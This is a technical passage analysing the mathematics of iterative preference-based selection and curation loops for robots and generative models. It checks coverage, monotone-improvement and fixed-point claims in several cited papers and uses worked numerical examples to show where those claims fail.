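The coverage premise requires an $M$ large enough that $M p_i(\tau) > p_{tar}(\tau)$. Rejection sampling needs a single $M$ that works for all trajectories, and Jing and colleagues state this requirement in words. However, their formula wrongly puts "for every trajectory" before the choice of $M$, so $M$ can differ between trajectories. This weaker condition, which Ma and colleagues assume in their version, only requires the robot to give nonzero probability to every trajectory that is possible under the target.

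If the list of trajectories is finite, the two conditions are equivalent, because the largest of the separate values works for all of them. With continuous actions, they can differ. Suppose the robot's action $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has the same standard deviation but mean 1. Every action is possible under both distributions, but the target density divided by the robot's is $\exp(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases, so no single $M$ is large enough. The robots in the experiments chose their actions from normal distributions, so the problem is realistic, although physical limits on a robot's joints can keep the ratio bounded.

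Even a finite $M$ may be impractical, because the user reviews an average of $M$ trajectories for each one she accepts. If a trajectory is 1,000 times rarer under the robot than under the target, $M$ must be at least 1,000. To collect 500 accepted trajectories, half of a batch in the simpler tasks, she would have to review about 500,000.

The four transfer tasks probably differ widely in coverage. If the car climbs each peak and the cheetah runs each way half of the time, $M$ is about 2 for both, and the user can follow the acceptance rule by dropping half of the batch. If the ant runs in all directions equally often and the user wants a range of ten degrees, $M$ is 36, and she must drop 35 of every 36 trajectories to follow the rule. $M$ could be even larger in Reacher, because an arm that reaches for one of two targets may hardly ever stop midway between them. These estimates are rough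 because Jing and colleagues do not report $M$. The estimates are consistent with the finding that Reacher was harder than MountainCar and that Ant was the hardest task.

The limit of one half lets the loop continue when $M$ is large by spreading the selection over several rounds. A user who keeps at least half of the batch can at most double the share of any kind of trajectory. With exact refitting, a 36-fold increase therefore takes at least six rounds, and a 1,000-fold increase at least ten. But in those rounds she keeps trajectories that she would drop under the acceptance rule, so the convergence argument no longer applies to her choices.

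Coverage must also persist from one round to the next, and finite batches can reduce it. A trajectory with a probability of one in 10,000 is missing from about 90% of batches of 1,000. The user cannot keep a trajectory she never sees, and returning dropped trajectories does not help because they come from the same batch. An exact refit would then remove the missing trajectory permanently. A neural network may do better in practice because it can generalise from similar trajectories and produce ones that were not in its training set. This may be how the arm learned to reach the midpoint. If so, the experiment succeeded partly because the refitting was inexact, whereas the convergence argument assumes exact refitting.

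### Two meanings of hidden cost

Jing and colleagues define a hidden cost that changes every round, because $C_i$ describes the robot's current distribution. But their experiments and part of their convergence argument still use the original definition from Ma and colleagues, in which the hidden cost is the fixed gap between the target task and the basic task, $C_{tar} - C_b$.

If the user recomputes the hidden cost every round, exact selection reaches the target distribution in one round, wherever the robot started. In the second round, the hidden cost is the same for every trajectory, $M$ can be 1, and she accepts the whole batch. This agrees with the stopping rule and the claim that acceptance probabilities approach 1, but it leaves no series of improvements for a convergence theorem to describe. Later rounds can only make up for departures from the ideal, such as the limit of one half,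 small batches and imperfect refitting. Jing and colleagues justify repeating the process on practical grounds, because too few trajectories usually remain after a selection and the learner has to generate more.

A user who recomputes the hidden cost also needs to know how often the robot currently produces each trajectory. People watching a batch of runs do not know this. Even a program would have to estimate it from the generator after the first round, which may be why the experiments kept the basic-task cost throughout.

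If the hidden cost stays fixed at $C_{tar} - C_b$, each round multiplies the distribution by the same factor again. Starting from $p_b \propto \exp(-C_b)$, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t(\tau) \propto \exp\big(-C_b(\tau) - t\,[C_{tar}(\tau) - C_b(\tau)]\big).$$

After one round, the exponent is $-C_{tar}$ and the robot has reached the target. After two rounds, it is $-2C_{tar} + C_b$ and the robot has moved past it. Jing and colleagues say that $p_{tar}$ "can be a fixed point" of this iteration when it starts from $p_b$, but this is true only if the hidden cost is the same for every trajectory, because another round multiplies $p_{tar}$ by $\exp(-C_h)$. The two tasks' costs would then differ only by a constant, and there would be nothing to transfer.

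The mistake seems to come from a proof that Jing and colleagues adapted. In soft Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, each new policy is proportional to $\exp(Q)$, where $Q$ measures the long-run value of each action under the previous policy. The algorithm recalculates $Q$ for every new policy without multiplying by the old one, so the policy stops changing once $Q$ does. With a fixed hidden cost, however, the selection loop keeps multiplying the old distribution by the same factor.

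Going past the target can make the robot worse. For example, a run can be fast in the wanted direction, slow in the wanted direction or fast the wrong way. Suppose these runs have basic-task costs of 0, 3 and 0, and target costs of 0, 1 and 3, so slowness matters less to the user than it does in the basic task. The fixed hidden costs are then 0, $-2$ and 3. The table ignores the limit of one half and the return of dropped trajectories.

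| Rounds | Fast, right way | Slow, right way | Fast, wrong way | Expected hidden cost | Expected target cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | −0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.1% | −1.46 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% | under 0.1% | −1.91 | 0.95 |

The first round produces the target distribution. After that, the expected hidden cost keeps falling while the expected target cost rises, because selection favours the run whose cost falls most from the basic task to the target task, rather than the run the user likes best.

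The stopping rule does not prevent this. Suppose the program always accepts the run with the lowest hidden cost and scales the other acceptance probabilities to match. It would reject 64% of a batch drawn from the target distribution, 23% from the next round's distribution and 4% from the one after that. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loop would stop only when 95% of the runs were slow.

The transfer experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose the cost in Half-Cheetah is minus the distance covered, counted in either direction for the basic task and only backward for the target task. Every backward run then has a hidden cost of zero, while a forward run has a hidden cost equal to the distance it covers. Repeated selection removes the forward runs but doesn't change the relative frequencies of the backward runs. In Reacher, if the costs measure the distance to the nearest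 goal, the hidden cost is lowest when the arm is at the midpoint, where the user wants it. Jing and colleagues measured success by the average target cost, which still falls in both tasks when selection continues past the target distribution.

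## When selection lowers the expected cost

The third premise of the hidden-cost argument is that every selection lowers an expected cost. If we know the selection weight, we can calculate the change in any expected cost with one line of algebra, which also shows which costs must fall and which can rise.

### The covariance identity

Let $C$ be any cost at all, whether or not the user cares about it. Selection turns $p$ into $p'(\tau) = p(\tau)w(\tau)/\mathbb{E}_p[w]$, so the new average of $C$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[Cw]/\mathbb{E}_p[w]$. Subtracting the old average gives

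$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[C] - \mathbb{E}_p[C] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[Cw] - \mathbb{E}_p[C]\,\mathbb{E}_p[w]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(C, w)}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]}.$$

The covariance is negative when low-cost trajectories tend to have large weights and positive when high-cost ones do. In the three-trajectory example, the round of pairwise choice gives the trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 weights of 1.408, 1 and 0.592. The covariance is $-0.272$ and the average weight is 1, so the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.728.

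The same formula applies to quantities that nobody is selecting for. Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and a program kept 2,500 of them by $K$-choice selection. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class. The average reward rose steadily over the rounds, but the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal. To see why, let $C$ be 1 for images of one class and 0 for all others, so that its average is that class's share. The share grows if images of the class have above-average weights, and they do if the classifier tends to be more confident about them.

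### The sign of the covariance

Suppose that a cheaper trajectory never has a smaller weight than a costlier one. Chebyshev's association inequality then implies that the covariance cannot be positive. To prove it, draw two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ independently from $p$. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(C, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C(\tau) - C(\tau'))(w(\tau) - w(\tau'))\big].$$

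If $\tau$ costs more than $\tau'$, the first bracket is positive and the second is zero or negative. If $\tau$ costs less, the signs are reversed. The product is therefore never positive, and neither is its average over pairs. If trajectories with lower cost always get strictly larger weight, the expected cost strictly falls unless all the trajectories the robot produces cost the same.

The proof uses only the order of the weights, so it applies to a user who accepts trajectories with any probability that decreases with cost, a user who keeps the best half, and a user who picks one of $K$ trajectories by the Luce rule. It still holds if dropped trajectories return to the batch, because the weights stay in the same order, although the gain is smaller.

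A stronger result is that selection of this kind never increases the chance of a run costing more than a given threshold, wherever the threshold lies. To see this, replace the cost with a quantity that is 1 when the cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. This quantity never decreases as cost rises, so selection cannot raise its average, which is the chance of exceeding the threshold. Selection therefore cannot improve the average cost by making most runs slightly better and a few much worse. Ferbach and colleagues prove the threshold result for $K$-choice selection by comparing the average weights above and below the threshold within each batch.

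### A complete proof of the improvement premise

Proposition 1 in the paper by Jing and colleagues is the improvement premise for the hidden cost $C_h$. They sketch a proof by comparing the plain average of $C_h$ over a batch with the average weighted by $\exp(-C_h)$, then assert that the weighted average is no higher "under linear expansion of cost".

They do not explain the phrase, but it probably means replacing $\exp(-C_h)$ with $1 - C_h$. The covariance of $C_h$ with this weight is $-\mathrm{Var}(C_h)$, which is never positive, so the conclusion follows. But the replacement is accurate only when the hidden costs are close to zero. If three trajectories have hidden costs of 0, 1 and 2, their approximate weights are 1, 0 and $-1$. A negative weight cannot describe how often a user keeps a trajectory, and if the three are equally common, the weights average to zero and cannot be normalised.

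None of this is needed. Because $\exp(-C_h)$ is a decreasing function of $C_h$, the association inequality proves Proposition 1 for hidden costs of any size.

The exponential weight also makes it possible to say exactly how large the improvement is. Since $\log(p'/p)$ equals $-C_h$ minus a constant, averaging it under $p$ and under $p'$ and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C_h] - \mathbb{E}_{p'}[C_h] = D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p).$$

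Selection lowers the expected hidden cost by the sum of the two divergences between the old and new distributions, so the fall is zero only if selection leaves the distribution unchanged. For three equally common trajectories with hidden costs 0, 1 and 2, the fall is 0.575. The linear expansion gives 0.667, the variance of the hidden cost.

### The hidden cost can fall while the target cost rises

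Proposition 1 is true, but it covers only the hidden cost, and the user cares about the target cost. Whether the target cost also falls depends on the sign of the covariance between $C_{tar}$ and $\exp(-C_h)$, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose three trajectories have target costs 0, 1 and 2, and the robot currently produces them in proportion to $\exp(-2C_{tar})$. This is the maximum-entropy model at a temperature of 0.5, which two rounds of selection with infinite $K$ would produce from a uniform distribution. The robot's implied cost is $2C_{tar}$, so the hidden cost is $C_{tar} - 2C_{tar} = -C_{tar}$. The user's least favorite trajectory has the lowest hidden cost because the robot produces it too rarely compared with the target distribution. A user who follows the rejection-sampling rule with the smallest possible $M$ would respond as follows.

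| | Target cost 0 | Target cost 1 | Target cost 2 | Expected hidden cost | Expected target cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | −0.149 | 0.149 |
| Chance of acceptance | 13.5% | 36.8% | 100% | | |
| After selection | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | −0.425 | 0.425 |

She accepts every copy of the worst trajectory and rejects most copies of the best one. The robot reaches the target distribution exactly, as the convergence argument implies, and the expected hidden cost falls, by Proposition 1, but the average run is now almost three times as costly to her as before.

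The rise of 0.276 in expected cost is consistent with the mathematics, because matching a distribution and minimising a cost are different aims, and the robot's expected cost was already lower than that of the distribution it was supposed to match. The target distribution minimises expected cost minus entropy, which falls by 0.116 because entropy rises by 0.391, more than the expected cost does. Someone who wants to infer a cost function from the robot's behaviour needs the target distribution, because $-\log p$ gives the target cost up to a constant only there, but someone who just wants the robot to run well has no reason to prefer it.

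The two aims agree while the robot is less selective than the target. If it produces trajectories in proportion to $\exp(-\alpha C_{tar})$, the hidden cost is $(1-\alpha)C_{tar}$. For $\alpha$ below 1, the hidden and target costs put trajectories in the same order and fall together. At $\alpha = 1$ selection has nothing left to do, and above 1 the order reverses. For other distributions there is an approximate version of this test when the hidden costs are small. The change in expected target cost is then about

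$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(C_{tar}, C_i) - \mathrm{Var}_p(C_{tar}),$$

where $C_i$ is the implied cost. The target cost falls if, across the robot's current runs, an extra unit of target cost goes with less than one extra unit of implied cost on average. A robot that starts on a loosely related task will usually pass this test, since its behaviour does not yet depend much on what the user wants.

A user who judges trajectories by target cost alone, for example by the Luce rule, gives weights that decrease with $C_{tar}$, so the expected target cost never rises, however selective the robot has become. But her choices also carry the robot past the target distribution. With rejection sampling, the loop can match that distribution, but the expected target cost can rise. Jing and colleagues' argument needs the loop to match the target distribution without raising the expected cost, and no single rule for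 the user ensures both unless all trajectories have the same target cost.

Proposition 1 applies to the same quantity in every round only if the hidden cost stays fixed. If the user recomputes the cost each round, progress is measured against a different cost each time, so a decrease in one round cannot be added to a decrease in the next.

### How much a round of K-choice selection gains

The association inequality fixes the direction of the change but not its size. Ferbach and colleagues give a lower bound on the size for $K$-choice selection, in their Lemma 2.2. They work with the exponential of the reward, which in terms of cost is $u(\tau) = e^{-C(\tau)}$. Let $u_*$ be the highest value of $u$ that the starting distribution reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Then

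$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(u)}{u_*}.$$

They call this an increase in the expected reward, although they average $e^r$ rather than $r$. An increase in one average does not generally imply an increase in the other, but here both increase because the selection weight rises with the reward, so the association inequality applies to each.

The proof starts from a single batch with values $u_1, \dots, u_K$. Under the Luce rule, the expected value of the user's pick is $\sum_i u_i^2 / \sum_i u_i$. This exceeds the plain average of the batch by

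$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(u_i - u_j)^2}{K\sum_i u_i},$$

a sum of squares over all pairs on her screen. The sum in the denominator is at most $Ku_*$. Each squared difference averages twice the variance, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which gives the lemma. In the printed proof the inequality signs after this step point the wrong way, but the exact expression before them supports the result.

In the three-trajectory example with pairwise choice, the lemma guarantees a gain of 0.067 in the average of $u$, and the true gain is 0.118. The factor $(K-1)/K$ rises from one half for pairs to nearly one for very large batches, so giving the user more options to compare can at most double the guaranteed gain.

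The dependence on variance matters more. A round gains much more when the robot's runs differ widely in quality than when they are nearly alike, so the loop removes clearly bad behaviour faster than small flaws. Near the end of the process, suppose the best trajectories cost 0 and a few remaining ones cost $\Delta$. The average of $u$ is then slightly below its maximum, and the lemma guarantees that each round removes a share of about $\frac{K-1}{K}(1 - e^{-\Delta})$ of this shortfall. For pairwise choice and $\Delta = 1$, the guaranteed share is 32% and the true share is 46%. For $\Delta = 0.1$, the guaranteed share is 4.8% and the true share is 5.0%, so halving the number of slightly inferior runs takes 14 rounds.

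The average of $u$ cannot exceed $u_*$, so its total gain over all rounds is bounded. Ferbach and colleagues deduce that the variances also have a finite sum and therefore shrink to zero. In the example, the variances of all rounds of pairwise choice add up to less than 1, so at most 99 rounds can have a variance of 0.01 or more.

The variance can be small when the loop has hardly begun as well as when it has nearly finished. Suppose one excellent trajectory has a cost 10 units lower than all the others. The variance of $u$ is about one in a million if the robot produces the excellent trajectory only once in a million runs, or if it produces anything else only once in a million runs. In both cases a round changes very little, so someone who watches only the rate of improvement could not tell whether the robot has learned the task.

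### Why a finite batch can get worse

All the results so far concern averages over the whole distribution. In practice, the user sees a finite batch and keeps or drops each trajectory, so her result can be worse than the average by chance.

This difficulty does not appear in the sketch by Jing and colleagues because their weighted average counts each trajectory in the batch in proportion to its selection probability, as if the user could accept a fraction of it. For that average, the association inequality holds in every batch, since one can treat the batch itself as a distribution. Real acceptances, however, are random. Suppose a batch has one trajectory with hidden cost 0 and one with hidden cost 1, and the user accepts them with probabilities of 50% and 18%, respectively. There is a 9% chance that she keeps only the worse one.

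Larger batches reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the expected improvement shrinks faster than the noise as the trajectories' hidden costs become more similar. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the hidden cost in a batch of $N$ trajectories, and suppose the user accepts about half of them. When $\sigma$ is small, the linear expansion is accurate and the expected fall in hidden cost is about $\sigma^2$. Chance shifts the average of the kept trajectories by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. In a batch of 1,000 trajectories with $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected fall is 0.01 and the noise is about 0.003, so the kept trajectories are worse on average than the batch in fewer than one round in a thousand. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the expected fall is 0.0001 and the noise is about 0.0003, so this happens in nearly four rounds out of ten.

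The robot's next batch adds its own sampling noise, and imperfect refitting can lose some of the gain. A loop that works correctly will therefore still have bad rounds as it settles. Monotone improvement is a property of the expected cost, so the average cost can still rise in some rounds.

### Learned costs that keep the right order

The association inequality needs only the order of the weights, which also helps when a method fits a reward model before changing the robot's behaviour. People's answers contain errors, so the fitted reward will differ from the true one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how wrong the fitted reward can be before training on it does harm. The paper calls a learned reward *rank-preserving* if, whenever the true reward is higher for one option than for another, the learned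 reward is too.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a rank-preserving learned reward is enough for policy improvement. If the reference policy gives every option some probability and the options are not all equally good, maximising such a reward with a divergence penalty of any strength $\beta$ gives a policy with a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference. The optimal policy is the reference multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalised, so the training amounts to one round of selection with that weight. Because the learned reward is rank-preserving, the weight increases with the true reward, and the result follows from the covariance identity and the association inequality. In their appendix, they use the same argument for methods like Direct Preference Optimization, which have no separate reward model.

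Nishimori and colleagues introduce that appendix proof by claiming that rank preservation is equivalent to policy improvement, but they prove only that rank preservation implies improvement, and the converse is false. For example, if three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 start with equal probabilities and the weights change these to 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.8, even though the weights favor the trajectory with cost 2 over the one with cost 1. Rank preservation is a demanding condition when the options are whole trajectories, because it requires the right order for every pair with different true rewards. In the example where the target cost rose, the acceptance rule completely reversed the order.

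Nishimori and colleagues obtain such a reward from faulty answers by training with *symmetric* loss functions, whose values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to a constant. If every answer has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the flips only rescale the total loss and add a constant, so the best-fitting reward stays the same. However, these losses recover only the order of the options, not the sizes of the gaps between them. In one experiment, a network learned from 10,000 pairs to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of the answers flipped, the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, ordered 69% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58% for the usual logistic loss. On two datasets of language model responses, also with 40% of the answers flipped, the sigmoid loss raised the rate at which an automated judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference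 responses from 79.6% to 82.1% on one and from 55.5% to 60.7% on the other.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options can occur, and errors that do not depend on the pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that people probably make more mistakes on similar answers. They also claim to cover one-sided errors, which favour whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. This claim seems to require that the options be listed in random order. Suppose the data almost always list option A first, the true preference is for A 45% of the time, and 40% of the answers in favour of the second option get flipped while none of the others do. A then wins about 67% of the recorded comparisons, so a learner would wrongly rank it above B, even though both error rates are below one half, as the theorem requires. Their motivating example, an annotator who favours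 one company's newer model regardless of its answers, has the same problem unless the bias follows the position on the screen.

### What one more comparison does to the learner

"Monotonicity" also has a meaning in preference learning that concerns the learning rule, not the sequence of rounds. If a user adds the answer "$y$ beats $z$" to the training data, the learner should rate $y$ higher than before. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true for a broad class of methods that includes Direct Preference Optimization.

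Their main result is about the gap between the two scores. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters at a strict local minimum of the training loss, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives there, and $g$ the gradient of the gap $s_y - s_z$. Adding the new comparison with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum slightly, and the gap changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,\ell'\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g,$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss on the new comparison. The slope is negative because a larger gap fits the answer better, and $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ is positive at a strict minimum if the gradient is not zero. The gap therefore grows. Bareilles and colleagues call this *local pairwise monotonicity*. It fails for some losses, such as that of Identity Preference Optimization, which pulls the gap towards a fixed value and can shrink a gap that is already larger. If the loss is convex in the parameters,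 as it is for scores that are linear in them, the result extends from tiny weights to any number of added comparisons. Neural networks do not satisfy that condition.

The gap can grow even when both scores fall, as long as the score of $z$ falls further than that of $y$. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama language models on a public set of comparisons and measured the scores of the preferred and rejected answers before and after each training step. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

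*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) produces the same effect with two parameters, so the effect does not require a large network. Option $a$ has the features $(1, 0)$, option $b$ has $(2, 0)$, and the score is a weighted sum of the features. When a user prefers $a$ to $b$, the learner lowers the weight of the first feature because $b$ has more of it. The score of $a$ falls and that of $b$ falls twice as far, while an option $c$ with features $(0, 1)$ keeps its score.

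This can make the robot's behaviour worse even when the user answers truthfully. Suppose trajectories $a$, $b$ and $c$ have target costs 0, 1 and 5, and the robot produces each in proportion to the exponential of its score. With both weights at zero, all three are equally likely and the expected cost is 2. If the user's comparison of $a$ and $b$ lowers the first weight to $-0.5$, the probabilities become 31%, 19% and 51%. The preferred trajectory $a$ is now more likely than $b$, as pairwise monotonicity requires, but both are less likely than before. The probability they lost has gone to $c$, which the user never saw, and the expected cost has risen to 2.7.

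The selection loop avoids this problem when the learner reproduces the kept trajectories exactly, because an extra copy of $a$ in the training set then raises the share of $a$ and lowers every other share. The problem arises when trajectories have parameters in common, so that evidence about one changes the others. Even a learner that responds perfectly to each answer does not protect against a malicious user who always prefers the costlier run.

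A model with a separate score for every option is monotone in the stronger sense that a comparison never lowers the preferred option's own score, but an option that nobody has compared keeps a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models with shared features have the same guarantee, provided the features satisfy a condition on how similar the options are. In their simplest example, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. A comparison between two videos from different channels then also updates the scores of other videos on those channels, and never lowers the preferred video's score. Bareilles and colleagues consider such a guarantee very unlikely for language models, because their sufficient condition has to hold across all possible answers to a prompt, whose number grows exponentially with length. The number of possible trajectories also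 grows exponentially with length.

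## Where repeated selection ends

If the expected cost is bounded and falls with each round of selection, it converges, but it may not reach its lowest possible value, and different distributions can have the same expected cost. Determining where a selection loop ends requires finding its *fixed points*, the distributions that another round leaves unchanged, and then working out which of them the loop approaches.

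Ferbach and colleagues show that when a user picks one of $K$ trajectories by the Luce rule, a distribution is a fixed point exactly when all the trajectories with positive probability have the same cost. Wei and colleagues prove the same result for a finite list of trajectories. If the costs differ, the average of $e^{-C}$ strictly rises in the next round, so the distribution must change. If the costs are equal, every trajectory has a weight of 1 and nothing changes. A robot that always produces the worst trajectory is therefore at a fixed point, since the user never sees a better one. Its expected cost never rises either, so monotone improvement can end at the best cost, the worst cost or anywhere in between.

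The target distribution gives positive probability to trajectories with different costs, so it is not a fixed point of this kind of selection. Jing and colleagues claim that it is a fixed point of their selection process, in which the user's probability of accepting a trajectory depends on the hidden cost.

### Testing the target distribution

With a fixed hidden cost $C_h = C_{tar} - C_b$, each round multiplies the distribution by $\exp(-C_h)$, so the robot reaches the target distribution after one round and then moves past it. The target is not optimal by the measure that selection improves. Jing and colleagues reason that the process must end at the target because selection can improve any distribution that is not optimal, but this would follow only if the target were optimal by that measure.

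The robot can even end up producing the trajectory that the user likes least. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have basic-task costs of 0, 1 and 4 and target costs of 0.5, 0 and 2. The user likes B best. C has the highest cost in both tasks, but its hidden cost (the target cost minus the basic-task cost) is the lowest at $-2$, compared with $-1$ for B and 0.5 for A.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected hidden cost | Expected target cost |
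|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.069 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 34.8% | 57.4% | 7.8% | −0.555 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | −1.110 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 49.3% | 49.3% | −1.470 | 0.993 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | −1.999 | 1.998 |

Only the first round helps the user. The expected hidden cost falls every round, but the expected target cost rises from the second round on and approaches 2, its maximum. The robot initially produces C about once in 76 runs, and eventually produces it in almost every run.

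In general, the distribution collapses onto the trajectories with the lowest hidden cost. The basic-task cost affects only how the robot divides its runs among these trajectories when several tie for the lowest. Returning a share of the dropped trajectories to the batch only slows the collapse.

The claim is true if the user instead recomputes the hidden cost every round, refitting is exact, and she knows how often the robot currently produces each trajectory. The target distribution is then the only fixed point. With $M = 2$, only about 0.02% of the total variation distance to the target remains after five rounds, even if the learner returns a tenth of the dropped trajectories.

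### The theorem that Jing and colleagues cite

To support convergence, Jing and colleagues refer to "certain regularity conditions" and cite *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017). They modelled their iteration on the version of soft Q-learning introduced in that paper, where the robot has a fixed, known reward and each new policy is proportional to $\exp(Q)$. The value $Q$ includes both the reward and the entropy of the robot's later choices, with the future discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. If $Q$ stays bounded, the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's for every state and action.

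This is also a monotone improvement result, which does not identify the limit by itself. Haarnoja and colleagues need a second argument, about the operation that computes new values from old ones. If two sets of values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, they differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ after the operation. Such an operation is a *contraction* and has exactly one fixed point. They also mention regularity conditions without listing any, but in their setting the contraction makes up for the omission.

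The selection loop with a fixed hidden cost has no such property. Each round adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds between two trajectories. Two robots that start with different odds therefore stay equally far apart on this scale, and neither robot's odds stop changing unless that amount is zero. A task with a single decision shows the difference, since $Q$ is then the reward whatever the policy. With costs of 0, 1 and 2, soft Q-learning gives the best option a probability of 67% after the first update and 67% after the second. A selection loop that starts from equal probabilities and multiplies them by $e^{-C}$ each round gives it 67% and then 87%.

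The two results also concern different quantities. Haarnoja and colleagues improve reward plus entropy, and the policy that maximises this sum spreads probability over many actions. Proposition 1 concerns the expected hidden cost without an entropy term, which is minimised by a collapsed distribution.

### Collapse onto the best trajectories

A user who picks by the Luce rule, using her target cost, does not lead the robot to a trajectory she dislikes. Ferbach and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 2.1, where she leads it instead. Let $C_*$ be the lowest cost that the starting distribution $p_0$ reaches, and suppose that trajectories with exactly this cost have positive probability at the start. Define $p_*$ as the starting distribution restricted to these best trajectories:

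$$p_*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)}{P_0(C = C_*)} \;\text{ if } C(\tau) = C_*, \qquad p_*(\tau) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

For any $K \ge 2$, $D(p_*\,\|\,p_t)$ then goes to zero as the number of rounds $t$ grows. The reverse divergence, $D(p_t\,\|\,p_*)$, stays infinite as long as the robot has any chance of producing a worse trajectory.

Trajectories of equal cost have equal weights, so selection never changes their relative frequencies. The divergence therefore equals $-\log P_t(C = C_*)$, and it is enough to show that the probability of the best trajectories tends to 1. The variance bound in Lemma 2.2 implies that the average of $e^{-C}$ rises by at least a fixed amount in every round where it is well short of its maximum. This can happen only finitely many times, so the average approaches the maximum. Another lemma rules out the robot getting stuck on trajectories that are almost the best.

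Unlike the target distribution, the limit depends on the starting distribution. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side and starts out going left nine times as often as right, it keeps that nine-to-one ratio in the limit, whereas the target distribution would give both routes the same probability. The best trajectories in $p_*$ are also only the best that the robot could produce at the start, so if the run the user wants was not among them, the loop ends at the best available substitute.

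The assumption of positive probability fails for many robots, because a cost that varies continuously may have no trajectories exactly at its minimum. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $K$ is infinite. The expected cost is then about 0.1 after ten rounds and 0.01 after a hundred, so it still approaches the minimum. But the distribution keeps narrowing, and the limit $p_*$ in the theorem does not exist. Ferbach and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with points from a mixture of eight Gaussians by making the reward constant, at its highest value, within a distance of 1 from the centre of one Gaussian. After five rounds of training, with pairwise choices after the first round, the generated points had gathered around that centre.

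The same collapse occurred with images when the CIFAR-10 loop ran for ten rounds with a different reward. This reward was 5 times the probability that the classifier gave to the class "airplane", so an image classified with certainty as an airplane had odds of 148 to 1 of being selected over one classified with certainty as something else. The average reward rose steadily, and the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes.

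The run that rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class is a better warning than one that rewards airplanes, because nobody had asked for its class proportions to change. Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, increased in that run. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the whole collection is from real images, got much worse, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of this to the unequal class proportions. Someone who inspected images one at a time would have seen them become more realistic and missed that the collection had become less like the real one.

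### Mixing in reference data

A simple way to prevent collapse is to add *reference data*, samples from a fixed distribution $p_{ref}$, to the training set in every round. For an image generator these could be real photographs, and for a robot they could be its original demonstrations. Let $\lambda$ now be the ratio of curated to reference data, so that the reference share is $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With exact refitting, the new distribution is

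$$p_{t+1}(\tau) = \alpha\,p_{ref}(\tau) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(\tau)\,H_K(\tau),$$

where $H_K$ is the $K$-choice weight under $p_t$. Every trajectory keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its reference probability. The robot therefore cannot permanently lose a trajectory that is present in the reference distribution, however unlucky one batch is or however much the user dislikes it.

Ferbach and colleagues begin with the case in which no one selects anything. Their Theorem 2.2 considers a generator with limited capacity, which retrains on real data and its own unfiltered output. If it starts close enough to the best-fitting model, it converges to that model exponentially fast when

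$$\lambda < \frac{a}{2L\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the distance between the best-fitting model and the real data, $a$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best fit, and $L$ bounds how quickly this curvature varies from one data point to another. The proof also requires $L\varepsilon < a$. An earlier proof by Bertrand and colleagues allowed at most a third of the training data to be synthetic. The new condition allows any share if the generator can fit the real data well enough. With a perfect fit, each round multiplies the parameter error by the synthetic share, so the error halves every round when half the data is synthetic.

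When a user selects the synthetic samples, the real data distribution is no longer a fixed point, because selection shifts probability towards what she prefers. Theorem 2.3 gives a lower bound on her gain when the loop starts at the reference distribution. In every later round, the average of $u = e^{-C}$ exceeds its reference value by at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{ref}(u)}{u_*},$$

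where $u_*$ is the highest value of $u$ at the start. The bound is cautious. With three equally common trajectories of cost 0, 1 and 2, pairwise choice and $\lambda = 1$, it guarantees a gain of 0.008. The true gain is 0.059 after one round and 0.119 in the limit.

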